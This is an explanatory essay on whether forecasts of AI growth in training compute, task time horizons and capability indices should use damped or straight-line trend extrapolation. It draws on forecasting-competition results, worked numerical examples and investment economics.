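# Should forecasts of AI growth be damped? Forecasting competitions and investment-driven trends

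## Damped and straight-line forecasts, and the AI trends in question

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by continuing the change seen in its past values. Firms use it to plan sales and stock, and AI researchers use it to estimate how capable AI systems will be in a few years. A straight-line forecast continues the latest trend unchanged, while a damped forecast lets the trend fade further into the future. In public forecasting contests that began in 1981, damped forecasts beat straight-line ones on average. Those contests drew mostly on business, economic and population figures, and it is not obvious that the result applies to AI. The computing used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, largely because companies keep deciding to spend more on it.

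### Holt's method and the damped trend

A time series is a list of values at regular intervals, such as a shop's sales each month. Its *level* is an estimate of where the series stands now, once the forecaster has smoothed away the latest random ups and downs. Its *trend* is the amount by which it tends to change per period, and the *forecast horizon* is the number of periods ahead that the forecast reaches. (The "time horizon" of an AI system, explained below, is something else entirely.)

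Charles Holt published the standard method for such series in 1957. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos describe it in a chapter of their forecasting textbook, *7.2 Trend methods*. Each new observation updates two estimates. The new level is a weighted average of the observation itself and the value that the old level and trend had predicted for it. The new trend is a weighted average of the latest change in level and the old trend. Both weights lie between 0 and 1, and a forecaster normally picks the values that would have given the smallest one-step errors on the past data. The forecast then runs on in a straight line on the ordinary scale:

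forecast h steps ahead = level + h × trend

In the chapter's example of Australian airline passengers from 1990 to 2016, the estimated final level is 72.5 million and the trend is 2.1 million a year, so the forecast is 74.6 million for the next year and 83.0 million for the fifth. The best weight for updating the trend was so close to zero that the estimated trend hardly changed over the 27 years.

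Lines of this kind tend to end up too high, especially at long horizons. The remedy that Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed was to multiply the trend by a damping parameter, φ, once more at every step:

forecast h steps ahead = level + (φ + φ² + ... + φ^h) × trend

With a level of 100, a trend of 10 and φ = 0.9, the damped forecast rises by 9 in the first step, 8.1 in the second and about 7.3 in the third. After five steps it is about 137, compared with 150 for the straight line. The increases keep shrinking, and their total never exceeds 90 because the sum in brackets approaches φ / (1 − φ), which is 9 here. The damped forecast therefore never passes 190, a level the straight line reaches in nine steps.

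When φ is 0, the forecast is flat, and when it is 1, the formula gives Holt's straight line. Above 1, each step adds more than the one before, which Gardner and McKenzie called "probably a dangerous option" for an automatic forecasting system. In practice the textbook keeps φ between 0.8 and 0.98. Across that range, the ceiling in the example above rises from 140 to 590. With φ = 0.9, the trend halves in just under seven steps, which is about seven months in a monthly series and seven years in a yearly one.

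Forecasters usually estimate φ from the data along with the other weights. A strong, steady trend should then produce a φ close to 1 and a forecast close to Holt's, while an erratic trend should produce a lower φ. Choosing the damped method therefore doesn't quite amount to assuming that growth will fade, unless the forecaster sets φ by hand to a value such as 0.9.

### The M-competitions

Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on 1,001 series from the first of the M-competitions, a series of forecasting contests organised by the researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first, in 1981, had seven participants, all personally invited, while the fifth, in 2020, drew 8,229 people from 101 countries. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* gives the number of series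 as 3,003 in the third and 100,000 in the fourth. The organisers hold back the end of each series, entrants forecast it from the earlier part, and the organisers compare the forecasts with what happened. In the first competition they held back the last six values of each yearly series, the last eight of each quarterly one and the last 18 of each monthly one. Entrants in most of these contests had only the past numbers to go on, so someone forecasting a manufacturer's output would not have known that the manufacturer had just ordered a second factory.

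### Ordinary and logarithmic scales

On an ordinary scale, equal distances represent equal amounts (10, 20, 30), so a straight line adds the same amount each period. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios (10, 100, 1,000), so a straight line multiplies by the same factor each period, which is an exponential trend. The two trends can fit the latest year's growth equally well and still diverge almost immediately.

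Suppose a series has risen from 20 to 100 in the past year, and suppose for simplicity that a forecaster takes 100 as the level and that single year's change as the trend. The trend is then either "plus 80" or "times 5". With φ = 0.9 for the damped versions, the forecasts are:

| Forecast | After 1 year | After 5 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, ordinary scale | 180 | 500 | none |
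| Damped, ordinary scale | 172 | 395 | 820 |
| Straight line, logarithmic scale | 500 | 312,500 | none |
| Damped, logarithmic scale | 426 | about 37,700 | about 195 million |

Damping on the logarithmic scale shrinks the yearly multiple from 5 to 4.3 in the first year of the forecast and to 2.6 by the fifth. This cuts the five-year forecast by a factor of eight, but it is still 75 times higher than the undamped straight line on the ordinary scale. The choice of scale therefore affects the forecast far more here than the choice of whether to damp.

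The M-competition methods mostly extended straight lines on the ordinary scale. Methods with a ratio trend also existed. OTexts' *7.4 A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*, another chapter of the same textbook, traces them to a 1969 classification and the damped version to 2003. Qiu's *Holt {aTSA}*, from the manual for a statistics package, gives the damped forecast as the level multiplied by the trend ratio raised to the power φ + φ² + ... + φ^h. But the textbook omits ratio trends on the grounds that they tend to forecast poorly. AI forecasters routinely take logarithms, so their undamped forecast is exponential growth, a far stronger claim than the straight lines that lost to damping in the competitions.

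### Three measures of AI growth

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers have raised it by running more chips side by side, training for longer, and buying better chips. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. Since 2023, a dollar has also bought about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly the fivefold growth in compute, though the figures do not cover quite the same years. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three-quarters of the growth in training compute therefore comes from growth in spending. People call the trend investment-driven because it continues only as long as someone keeps agreeing to spend much more.

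The *time horizon* measures what AI agents can do by how long the same tasks take people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The tasks ranged from picking the shell script out of four file names, which took seconds, to longer ones such as making a financial testing tool run 30 times faster, which took a working day. METR then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve relating its chance of success to how long the task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025).

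A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long the agent works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do everything a person does in two hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that improvement was still rapid and increasingly difficult to measure.

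Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of models' time horizons against their release dates, and found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. But equal steps on that logarithmic scale may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficult the tasks are for AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same doubling time would therefore represent a different pace of improvement in each range.

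The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, into one scale. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it, which now happens within years or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It assigns every AI system a capability and every benchmark a difficulty. The predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. A fitting procedure finds the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the recorded scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its zero point and unit size are conventions, as they are for degrees Celsius, so double the score does not mean double the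 capability.

Since late 2024 the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, in a straight line on the ordinary scale. This is nearly equivalent to an exponential trend in time horizon, because Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises roughly in step with the logarithm of the time horizon, as it does with the logarithm of training compute. The capability frontier, meaning the models that were the most capable yet at release, had been rising by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale. By the paper's conversion formula, this multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year. Damping the index on its ordinary scale therefore amounts to damping the time horizon on a logarithmic scale. With φ = 0.9, five years of progress would come to about 2.0 units instead of 2.75, which by the same formula makes the predicted time horizon about 14 times shorter.

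Forecasters who overlook this can apply a second exponential without meaning to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several curves on the plain ECI and on the logarithm of the time horizon. It notes that an exponential curve through the logged series implies double-exponential growth in the time horizon itself, where the growth rate also grows exponentially.

The two capability measures depend on investment less directly than training compute does. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would have raised capability by around 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) even with training compute held fixed. Developing better algorithms also takes money, for researchers' salaries and computing for experiments, but the resulting progress is harder to predict than the number of chips a budget will buy.

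### The question and the two answers

One view is that forecasters should damp these trends for the same reasons as other series. Trends that look steady often fade, nobody can tell from the past values when this one will, and a cautious forecast limits the damage from being wrong. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) presents the method as a way to forecast cautiously. The other view is that AI growth has a known cause which is still operating. Competition entrants mostly had only the numbers in each series, while someone forecasting AI growth can also look at budgets, chip orders and data centres under construction. On this view, the forecaster should extend the trend on the logarithmic scale without damping until there is a specific reason to expect the cause to weaken.

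A damped forecast doesn't have to express a belief that growth will slow. Some researchers do argue that it will. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data to estimate when growth in the time horizon is fastest. METR keeps to the exponential trend because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the data can greatly change the ceiling of a fitted S-curve. A forecaster who takes no position on this dispute can still damp the trend as a hedge, choosing a number between the possible outcomes to keep the expected error small, without claiming that the outcome will land there.

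Whether growth will slow is a separate question from when it will slow, and from which single forecast is best while nobody knows. An electricity planner may be certain that training compute cannot grow fivefold a year forever, but have no idea whether the change will come in 2027 or 2035, and still need one figure for 2030.

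## Why a damped trend can be the best forecast

A forecaster might let a trend fade for three reasons. The measured trend may be partly due to luck, growth rates may tend to return to an average, or the trend may stop altogether at an unpredictable time. Each reason depends on a different assumption about the series, and a series can satisfy one without satisfying the others. For example, a long, clean record leaves little reason to worry about luck, but the trend could still stop suddenly.

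### Luck in the measured trend

Suppose a shop's sales have grown by an average of 12% a year over the past four years. Luck has pushed each year's growth above or below the shop's true underlying trend, and over only four years it may not have cancelled out. Suppose we also know that the true trends of similar shops average zero, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5 percentage points. A true trend of 12% would then be very unusual, and it is more plausible that the true trend is about 6% and the shop had some good years.

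If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, the best estimate is:

estimated trend = m + w × (measured trend − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here m is the average trend among similar shops and τ is the standard deviation of their trends. The standard deviation of one shop's yearly growth around its own trend is σ, and n is the number of years. If σ is 10 points, w is 25 / (25 + 100/4) = 0.5, and the forecaster should cut the measured 12% to 6%. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It becomes much weaker when the data are less noisy or the record is longer:

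| Noise in yearly growth (σ) | Estimate after 4 years | Estimate after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| 2 points | 11.5% | 11.9% |

These figures assume that each year's luck permanently raises or lowers the level of the shop's sales. Under that assumption, doubling the number of points halves the variance of the estimated slope. If the points instead lie along a fixed line and the errors are only measurement mistakes, doubling them cuts the variance about eightfold.

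Choosing m is harder than the arithmetic, because the forecaster has to decide which other series are comparable. When a series is very short, using data from comparable series can still improve the forecast. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) cites a study by Wright and Stern of new pharmaceutical products, each with only 13 weeks of sales data. Using the average growth of similar products cut the percentage error by 43% compared with a standard marketing model.

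Some methods reduce every trend. Gardner notes that one successful method, called Theta, is equivalent to smoothing the level and adding half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data, so w is always one half, however noisy the trend is. Lewandowski's FORSYS, a commercial system that many European companies used, took noise into account but still damped every series to some degree. Gardner and McKenzie found that when a series really had a strong trend, FORSYS's long-range forecasts fell well below the data.

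Shrinkage also doesn't explain why a forecast trend should weaken over time. It cuts the shop's 12% to 6% for next year and keeps it at 6% through the tenth. Luck in the data is a reason to forecast a less steep trend, but to justify one that fades with the forecast horizon, the forecaster has to expect the true trend to change.

### Growth rates that return to an average

Even a perfectly measured growth rate may not last. A simple model of regression to the mean is:

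g(t+1) = μ + ρ(g(t) − μ) + error

The growth rate in period t is g(t), its long-run average is μ, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the gap between them remains after each period. If growth is 7%, the average is 2% and ρ is 0.8, the forecast is 6% for the next period, 5.2% for the one after and about 4.6% for the third. The expected growth rate h periods ahead is μ + ρ^h × (g − μ), and adding these up gives the total growth over h periods:

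total growth = h × μ + (ρ + ρ² + ... + ρ^h) × (g − μ)

When μ is zero, this is exactly the damped trend, with ρ in place of φ. Using the ordinary damped forecast therefore means assuming that growth will eventually fade to nothing. If μ is not zero, the forecast approaches a sloping line and never levels off. Forecasting software offers this version too. R Documentation's *add.semilocal.linear.trend* describes a model whose slope drifts back to "a potentially nonzero value" and recommends it for long-term forecasts over a model whose slope wanders freely.

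National incomes are a good example, because their average growth is clearly above zero. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared the growth of income per person in successive decades for up to 142 countries. A country that grew one percentage point faster than others in one decade grew only 0.2 to 0.4 points faster in the next. Growth in one decade explained 6% to 13% of the differences in growth between countries in the following decade. The worldwide average was about 2% a year, and China had been growing at 9%, so a coefficient of 0.3 gives a forecast for China of about 4% a year for the next decade. Fast growth persisted more than slow growth, and using the coefficient for above-average countries (0.44) raises the forecast to about 5%. The OECD was then forecasting a higher rate for China, 6.6% a year up to 2030.

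Extrapolation works well for a country that is already growing at the average rate. Before the First World War, Danish income per person was growing by 1.9% a year. Pritchett and Summers extended that rate over 94 years and got $23,212 for 2010, close to the actual figure of $23,513. Damping the trend to zero would have made this forecast far too low, while damping it towards 2% would have changed it only modestly.

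Armstrong and colleagues similarly argue that damping stops being cautious when it pulls a technology forecast away from a consistent long-term trend whose causes are likely to persist. Their example is Moore's law, which they give as a doubling of computer performance roughly every two years. When recent growth conflicts with the long-term trend, they would move the forecast gradually towards that trend. Gardner objects that he knows of no evidence for doing so. A product's sales growth drops sharply once its growth phase ends, and a forecaster who pulls the new, lower rate back towards the old one will overestimate sales. The disagreement is about whether the long-term trend still applies, which a formula cannot determine.

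The choice of μ matters more the further ahead the forecast reaches. Suppose training compute is growing fivefold a year and ρ is 0.8 on the logarithmic scale. If growth fades to zero, compute will be 76 times today's level after five years and about 310 times after ten. But if chip performance per dollar kept rising about 1.5-fold a year, as it recently has, while spending gradually stopped growing, compute growth would fade towards that rate. Compute would then be about 190 times today's level after five years and 4,200 times after ten. Past values of training compute help little in choosing between these forecasts, since growth has been fast throughout the period that matters and there aren't 142 comparable series to average.

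### Trends that end without warning

Many of the countries in Pritchett and Summers' data slowed abruptly, whereas regression to the mean describes a gradual slowdown. They list 28 episodes in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, though their method could not detect episodes shorter than eight. By 2010, when the data end, 21 episodes had ended, 19 of them in slower growth, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%. Brazil grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years. If countries slow down suddenly but at different times, their average growth rate still declines smoothly, even though almost no individual country follows that path.

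McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, built a model of sudden changes like these. By their own account, they had introduced damping in 1985 for practical reasons, and after some twenty years of good results it still had "no compelling rationale". Their model replaces the fixed damping parameter with a random switch, A:

new value = old level + A × old trend + error

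In each period, A is 1 with probability φ and 0 otherwise. When A is 1, the old trend continues with a small random adjustment. When A is 0, a new trend replaces it and is as likely to point down as up.

The old trend survives each period with probability φ, so it survives h periods with probability φ^h. It contributes its full amount in each period it survives and nothing after that, so its average contribution in period h is φ^h times the trend. Adding up the contributions from all h periods gives the damped forecast, (φ + φ² + ... + φ^h) × trend. McKenzie and Gardner proved that no other forecast has a smaller expected squared error in this model.

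φ is then the probability that the present trend survives another period. On average, the trend survives φ / (1 − φ) more periods, which is one period when φ is 0.5, four when it is 0.8 and nine when it is 0.9. The damped forecast therefore never rises by more than that many periods of growth at the present rate. Gardner treats this ratio as a measure of how risky extrapolation is, and considers it foolish to extrapolate any trend when φ is 0.5.

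Because of the model, its creators now regard a trend that can break as more realistic than a straight line (on the ordinary scale). They had thought of the straight line as the natural description of a trend, and of damping as a correction for long horizons, where straight lines eventually fail. A straight line approximates a trend that can break well for a few periods, because a break is unlikely to come so soon.

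McKenzie and Gardner showed that a model with a smoothly fading trend and a model with a random switch give the same forecasts for the same φ, so a reader cannot tell from a damped curve whether its author expects a gradual slowdown or a sudden one. But the prediction intervals (the ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability) have to be much wider if the breaks are sudden.

In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) describe one model in which a constant trend drops to zero at a random time and stays there, and another in which it jumps to a new slope. If new slopes average μ instead of zero, the forecast trend fades towards μ, as it does under regression to the mean. When they fitted the damped trend method to the series of the third M-competition, they found some damping in 70% or 84% of them, depending on how they set the starting values.

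All these versions assume that the chance of a break never changes, so a trend that has run for 20 years is as likely to break next year as one that began last year. But the chance can change when investment drives the trend. For instance, it can fall when a company has already ordered next year's equipment and rise when a company is running out of money.

The chance of a break is also hard to estimate when a series has never had one. *Random coefficient state-space model* (Sbrana and Silvestrini, 2022) provides a simple way to estimate the parameters of McKenzie and Gardner's model, but a single unbroken run contains little information about breaks, whatever the method. A forecaster who starts by treating every survival probability as equally likely, then sees a trend survive ten years, should give it an 11 in 12 chance of surviving the next. After two years, the chance would be 3 in 4.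 The calculation doesn't depend on how fast or how smoothly the series grew.

### A worked example

Suppose that a quantity is growing fivefold a year. Each year there is an 80% chance that growth continues and a 20% chance that it stops for good. Today's value is 1. After five years there are six possible outcomes:

| Years of growth before the stop | Value after five years | Probability |
|---|---|---|
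| 0 | 1 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 16.0% |
| 2 | 25 | 12.8% |
| 3 | 125 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 625 | 8.2% |
| 5 (no stop yet) | 3,125 | 32.8% |

The straight line on the logarithmic scale gives 5⁵ = 3,125. This is the most likely single outcome, but the value has a two-thirds chance of being lower.

The median is the value that splits the probability in half. The chance of ending at 25 or below is 48.8%, and the chance of ending at 125 or below is 59.0%, so the median is 125.

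Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives a mean of 0.2 + 0.8 + 3.2 + 12.8 + 51.2 + 1,024, or about 1,090. The case in which growth never stops accounts for 94% of the mean, although its probability is only about one in three.

The damped forecast on the logarithmic scale uses the average number of years of growth. The chance of growth is 0.8 in the first year, 0.64 in the second, and so on. Over five years, these chances sum to 2.69 years of growth, so the forecast is 5 to the power 2.69, or about 76. However long the period, the sum never exceeds four years, so the forecast never exceeds 5⁴ = 625.

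These four answers already differ by a factor of 41, and over longer horizons they have little in common:

| Forecast | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, logarithmic scale | 5 | 125 | 3,125 | 9.8 million |
| Mean | 4.2 | 68 | 1,090 | 1.1 million |
| Median | 5 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Damped, logarithmic scale | 3.6 | 23 | 76 | 313 |

The median follows the straight line for three years and then stays flat, because the chance of at least three years of growth is 51.2% and the chance of at least four is 41.0%. The mean keeps rising without limit. It soon grows by a factor of about 4 a year (5 × 0.8), which is close to a straight line with a lower slope on the logarithmic scale. Only the damped forecast bends gradually, although all four forecasts describe the same beliefs about the future.

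### Which error measure makes which forecast right

None of these numbers is the best forecast until someone has decided how to score the errors. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that asking for a forecast without naming the measure, and then scoring it with whatever measure comes to hand, is not a meaningful exercise. The standard results, applied to the fifth year of the example, are:

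| Error measure | Best forecast | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 1,090 |
| Absolute error | Median | 125 |
| Squared error of the logarithm | Mean of the logarithms | 76 |
| Percentage error (error ÷ outcome) | Median weighted towards low outcomes | 1 |
| Relative error (error ÷ forecast) | Median weighted towards high outcomes | 3,125 |

Squared error penalizes large misses very heavily, so the forecast can't be too far from 3,125. Absolute error counts every unit of a miss equally, so raising the forecast by one unit reduces the error by one if the outcome is higher and increases it by one if the outcome is lower. These effects balance at the median, which is therefore the best forecast under absolute error. Squaring the error after taking logarithms treats a forecast ten times too high as just as bad as one ten times too low. McKenzie and Gardner's proof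 also applies here, because the trend adds the same amount each year on the logarithmic scale. The damped forecast on that scale is therefore best for someone who measures errors as ratios and wants above all to avoid enormous ones.

Percentage error, which divides the error by the actual value, favors a forecast of no growth, even though there is an 80% chance of some growth. A forecast of 1 can never be more than 100% too low, even if the value reaches 3,125, but a forecast of 3,125 is more than 300,000% too high if growth stops at once. Relative error divides by the forecast instead and has the opposite bias, which makes the straight line the best forecast. The straight line would also be best if the forecaster earned a prize only for hitting the exact outcome.

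Gneiting shows how badly an error measure can mislead in a simulation with 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset's value. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and reported the correct mean each day. A "pessimist" who always predicted 0.05 had a percentage error about one-eighteenth as large as that forecaster's, and an "optimist" who always predicted 5 had the lowest relative error. Yet in three business surveys that Gneiting collected, published between 1995 and 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage error. Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, explains that percentage error systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low, and examines the logarithm of prediction divided by outcome as an alternative.

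Gardner and McKenzie's 1985 test of damping used percentage errors, which favor lower forecasts. For a growing series, a damped forecast is lower than a straight line, so the measure would have given damping some advantage. The advantage was probably modest, because the plausible forecasts for a business or population series rarely range from no growth to 3,000-fold growth.

A real planner would usually start from the costs of having too little or too much electricity capacity. If each unit of shortage has one fixed cost and each unit of surplus has another, the best forecast is a quantile, a value that the outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding. In the example, a planner should build for 3,125 if a unit of shortage costs more than about twice as much as a unit of surplus. The planner shouldn't expand at all if a unit of surplus costs more than four times as much as a unit of shortage.

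If the annual survival probability were above 87%, growth would more likely than not last all five years, and the median would also be 3,125. Someone who minimises absolute error would then have no reason to damp a five-year forecast, even if they were certain that growth must stop eventually.

### What a hedge leaves out

The damped forecast of 76 is a hedge, and the actual value in this example can never equal it. The nearest possible outcomes, 25 and 125, have a combined probability of only 23%. The two extreme outcomes, in which growth stops in the first year or lasts all five, have a combined probability of more than half. The forecast is still correct for its error measure because it limits the size of the miss in both directions.

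A good hedge can also be wrong in the same direction most of the time. The damped forecast for the first year is 3.6, but there is an 80% chance that the value will be 5. Someone who makes a new forecast every year will be too low by a factor of 1.4 each year that growth lasts, then too high by a factor of 3.6 in the year it stops. On the logarithmic scale, these misses cancel out on average. A run of forecasts that were all too low is therefore weak evidence against damping, unless the run is longer than the assumed survival probability would make likely.

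The damped curve levels off gradually, so it looks like a prediction of a gradual slowdown. If growth did fade gradually, outcomes near 76 would be the most likely. If growth can instead stop suddenly, the distribution of outcomes has one peak at no growth and a higher one at uninterrupted growth, and the curve passes between them. A planner who sees only the curve might build a plant 76 times the present size, which would be too small or too large in every possible case. If the planner knew about both peaks, they might build little at first, secure the land and grid connections for a much larger plant, and wait a year to see whether growth continues.

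## Why investment can carry a trend forward, and how it can stop

A random switch is a reasonable model when nobody can see what keeps a trend going, but much of what sustains the growth of AI computing is visible. Companies sell access to their models, spend the revenue and a lot of outside funding on chips and data centres, and use those to train and run better models.

### The loop from revenue to compute

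*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, includes a larger version of this loop in which AI also expands the economy, freeing more money for investment.

A stripped-down loop fits in one line. Suppose that a 1% increase in a company's compute raises its revenue by β percent the following year, and that the company spends a fixed share of revenue on compute. On the logarithmic scale, the growth of compute is then:

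growth next year = x + β × growth this year

Here x is all the growth that comes from outside the loop. Cheaper chips, better algorithms, new customers for existing models, and investors who fund more spending per dollar of revenue all add to it. Growth stays constant only if x equals (1 − β) × growth. It slows if x is smaller and speeds up if x is larger.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the only outside contribution from now on were the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, growth would continue like this:

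| β | Growth in each of the next three years | Eventual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0×, 2.6×, 2.4× | 2.25× |
| 0.7 | 4.0×, 3.9×, 3.9× | 3.9× |
| 1 | 6×, 9×, 13.5× | no limit |

For any β below 1, this is the equation for regression to the mean, with β in place of ρ. So a feedback loop alone is not an argument against damping. Growth can fade, hold steady or accelerate depending on how strong the loop is, and fairly small differences in β matter a great deal.

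β is hard to measure. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and another 3.5-fold by August 2026. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, so β would be close to 1 if compute had caused all of the revenue growth. But some of the growth came from better algorithms, and some from diffusion, as customers took up models that already existed. You and Bye expect diffusion to slow significantly after a few years unless each new level of capability starts a new round of adoption. OpenAI's revenue growth slowed after the surge that followed the launch of ChatGPT, from more than tenfold in 2023 to threefold in 2024. The coding agents behind the 2026 surge could also be raising growth only temporarily, in which case x is high for now and β may be no higher than before.

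### Construction times and the cost of changing plans

*Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1982) presents a model of the business cycle in which new capital takes four quarters to build, with spending spread evenly across them. If firms have been starting projects at a steady rate and then start no new ones, their spending falls to 75% of its old level in the first quarter, 50% in the second, 25% in the third and zero in the fourth.

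The lag is longer for the largest data centres. Epoch AI puts the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power at about 2.1 years, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over one year to about 3.6. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI infers the dates from permits, company statements and occasional satellite images. Capacity that opens today therefore reflects decisions from about two years ago. If the number of new projects grew by a constant ratio until December 2026 and then stopped growing, openings would keep growing at that ratio until about the end of 2028.

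Economists also model a cost of changing the rate of investment. In Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans (2005), in *Nominal Rigidities and the Dynamic Effects of a Shock to Monetary Policy*, the capital that a firm adds is:

new capital = investment × [1 − S(investment ÷ last period's investment)]

The function S is the fraction of its investment spending that the firm wastes. It is zero when investment stays the same and rises increasingly fast as investment moves away from last period's level in either direction. One interpretation is that firms have to learn how to invest at a given rate. If S is quadratic, with the curvature that Christiano and colleagues estimated, a firm wastes about 1% of the money when it raises investment by 10% within a quarter, and about 11% when it raises it by 30%. Firms in the model therefore change investment gradually. In US data from 1965 to 1995, investment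 peaked about a year and a half after an unexpected loosening of monetary policy and returned to its old level after about three years.

This cost gives a firm a reason to maintain its level of investment, but not to keep increasing it. A company that spent $50 billion on chips last year avoids the cost entirely by spending $50 billion again. For the cost to sustain growth, it has to depend on departures from the firm's usual growth rate, as it does in the version that *What Explains the Lagged Investment Effect?* (Eberly, Rebelo and Vincent, 2011) fitted to company accounts.

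Their data on 194 large American firms from 1981 to 2003 also show how long the momentum lasts. The best predictor of a firm's investment, relative to its capital, was the same ratio a year earlier, which alone explained 57% of the variation. The firm's market valuation and cash flow together explained 34%. Since investment divided by capital is roughly the growth rate of the capital stock plus depreciation, its persistence is a reasonable proxy for φ. The estimates run from about 0.4 to 0.6 a year. At 0.5, only about 6% of an unusually high growth rate is left after four years. The sample favoured stable, established firms, so the estimates may be too low for AI companies, but they are far below the 0.8 to 0.98 that forecasters normally use.

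### Rivals and shared expectations

Because of the construction lag, an AI company has to order capacity for customers it doesn't have yet. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finance chief on how small differences in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes. For example, sales that grow 10% a month will be 9.8 times larger after two years, while sales that grow 8% a month will be 6.3 times larger. A company that builds for 10% growth and gets 8% will have over 50% more capacity than it can use.

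Companies also lose out if they order too little. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Anthropic was metering use at peak hours and OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora, partly to free up compute. Competition makes the losses larger, since customers who can't get service from one company may go to another, and investors may follow. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI was using its lead in compute as a selling point. One company's large order thus gives the others a reason to order more. This pressure has a limit, though. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that losing customers for a while is better than going bankrupt by overestimating demand.

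The risk of overbuilding looks small for now because demand is so far ahead of supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold. Growth in demand could slow considerably before new data centres stood idle.

The build-out also depends on expectations. Chipmakers expand because they expect orders from AI companies, AI companies place orders because they expect customers, and lenders lend because they expect both. As long as everyone expects growth, one disappointing quarter need not change anyone's plans. But each plan makes sense only if the others go ahead, so if one large participant cuts back, the rest have good reason to do the same.

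### Growth that needs ever larger sums

A constant ratio means each year's increase is larger than the last. Anthropic and OpenAI can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's working AI compute, since Epoch AI estimates they used only 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. But if their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will be using about 80% of the total within five years.

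After that, fourfold growth would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, about 15% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. In a similar calculation for revenue, You and Bye find that it would reach the size of the current world economy after about six more years of tripling.

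The constant-survival model in the previous section leaves this out, since it makes a break just as likely at $10 trillion as at $10 billion. Suppose instead that the chance of a break is 5% in the coming year and doubles every year as the sums grow:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break that year, if growth has lasted until then | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
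| Chance that growth lasts through the year | 95% | 86% | 68% | 41% | 8% |

The second row adds up to about 3.0 expected years of growth over five years, the same as a constant φ of 0.83. But after three years the rising risk gives 2.5 years of growth and the constant φ only 2.1, so with fourfold annual growth the standard damped forecast would be about 40% too low at that point. The constant φ damps too much at first and too little later. To match the rising risk, φ would have to fall from 0.95 in the first year to 0.2 in the fifth.

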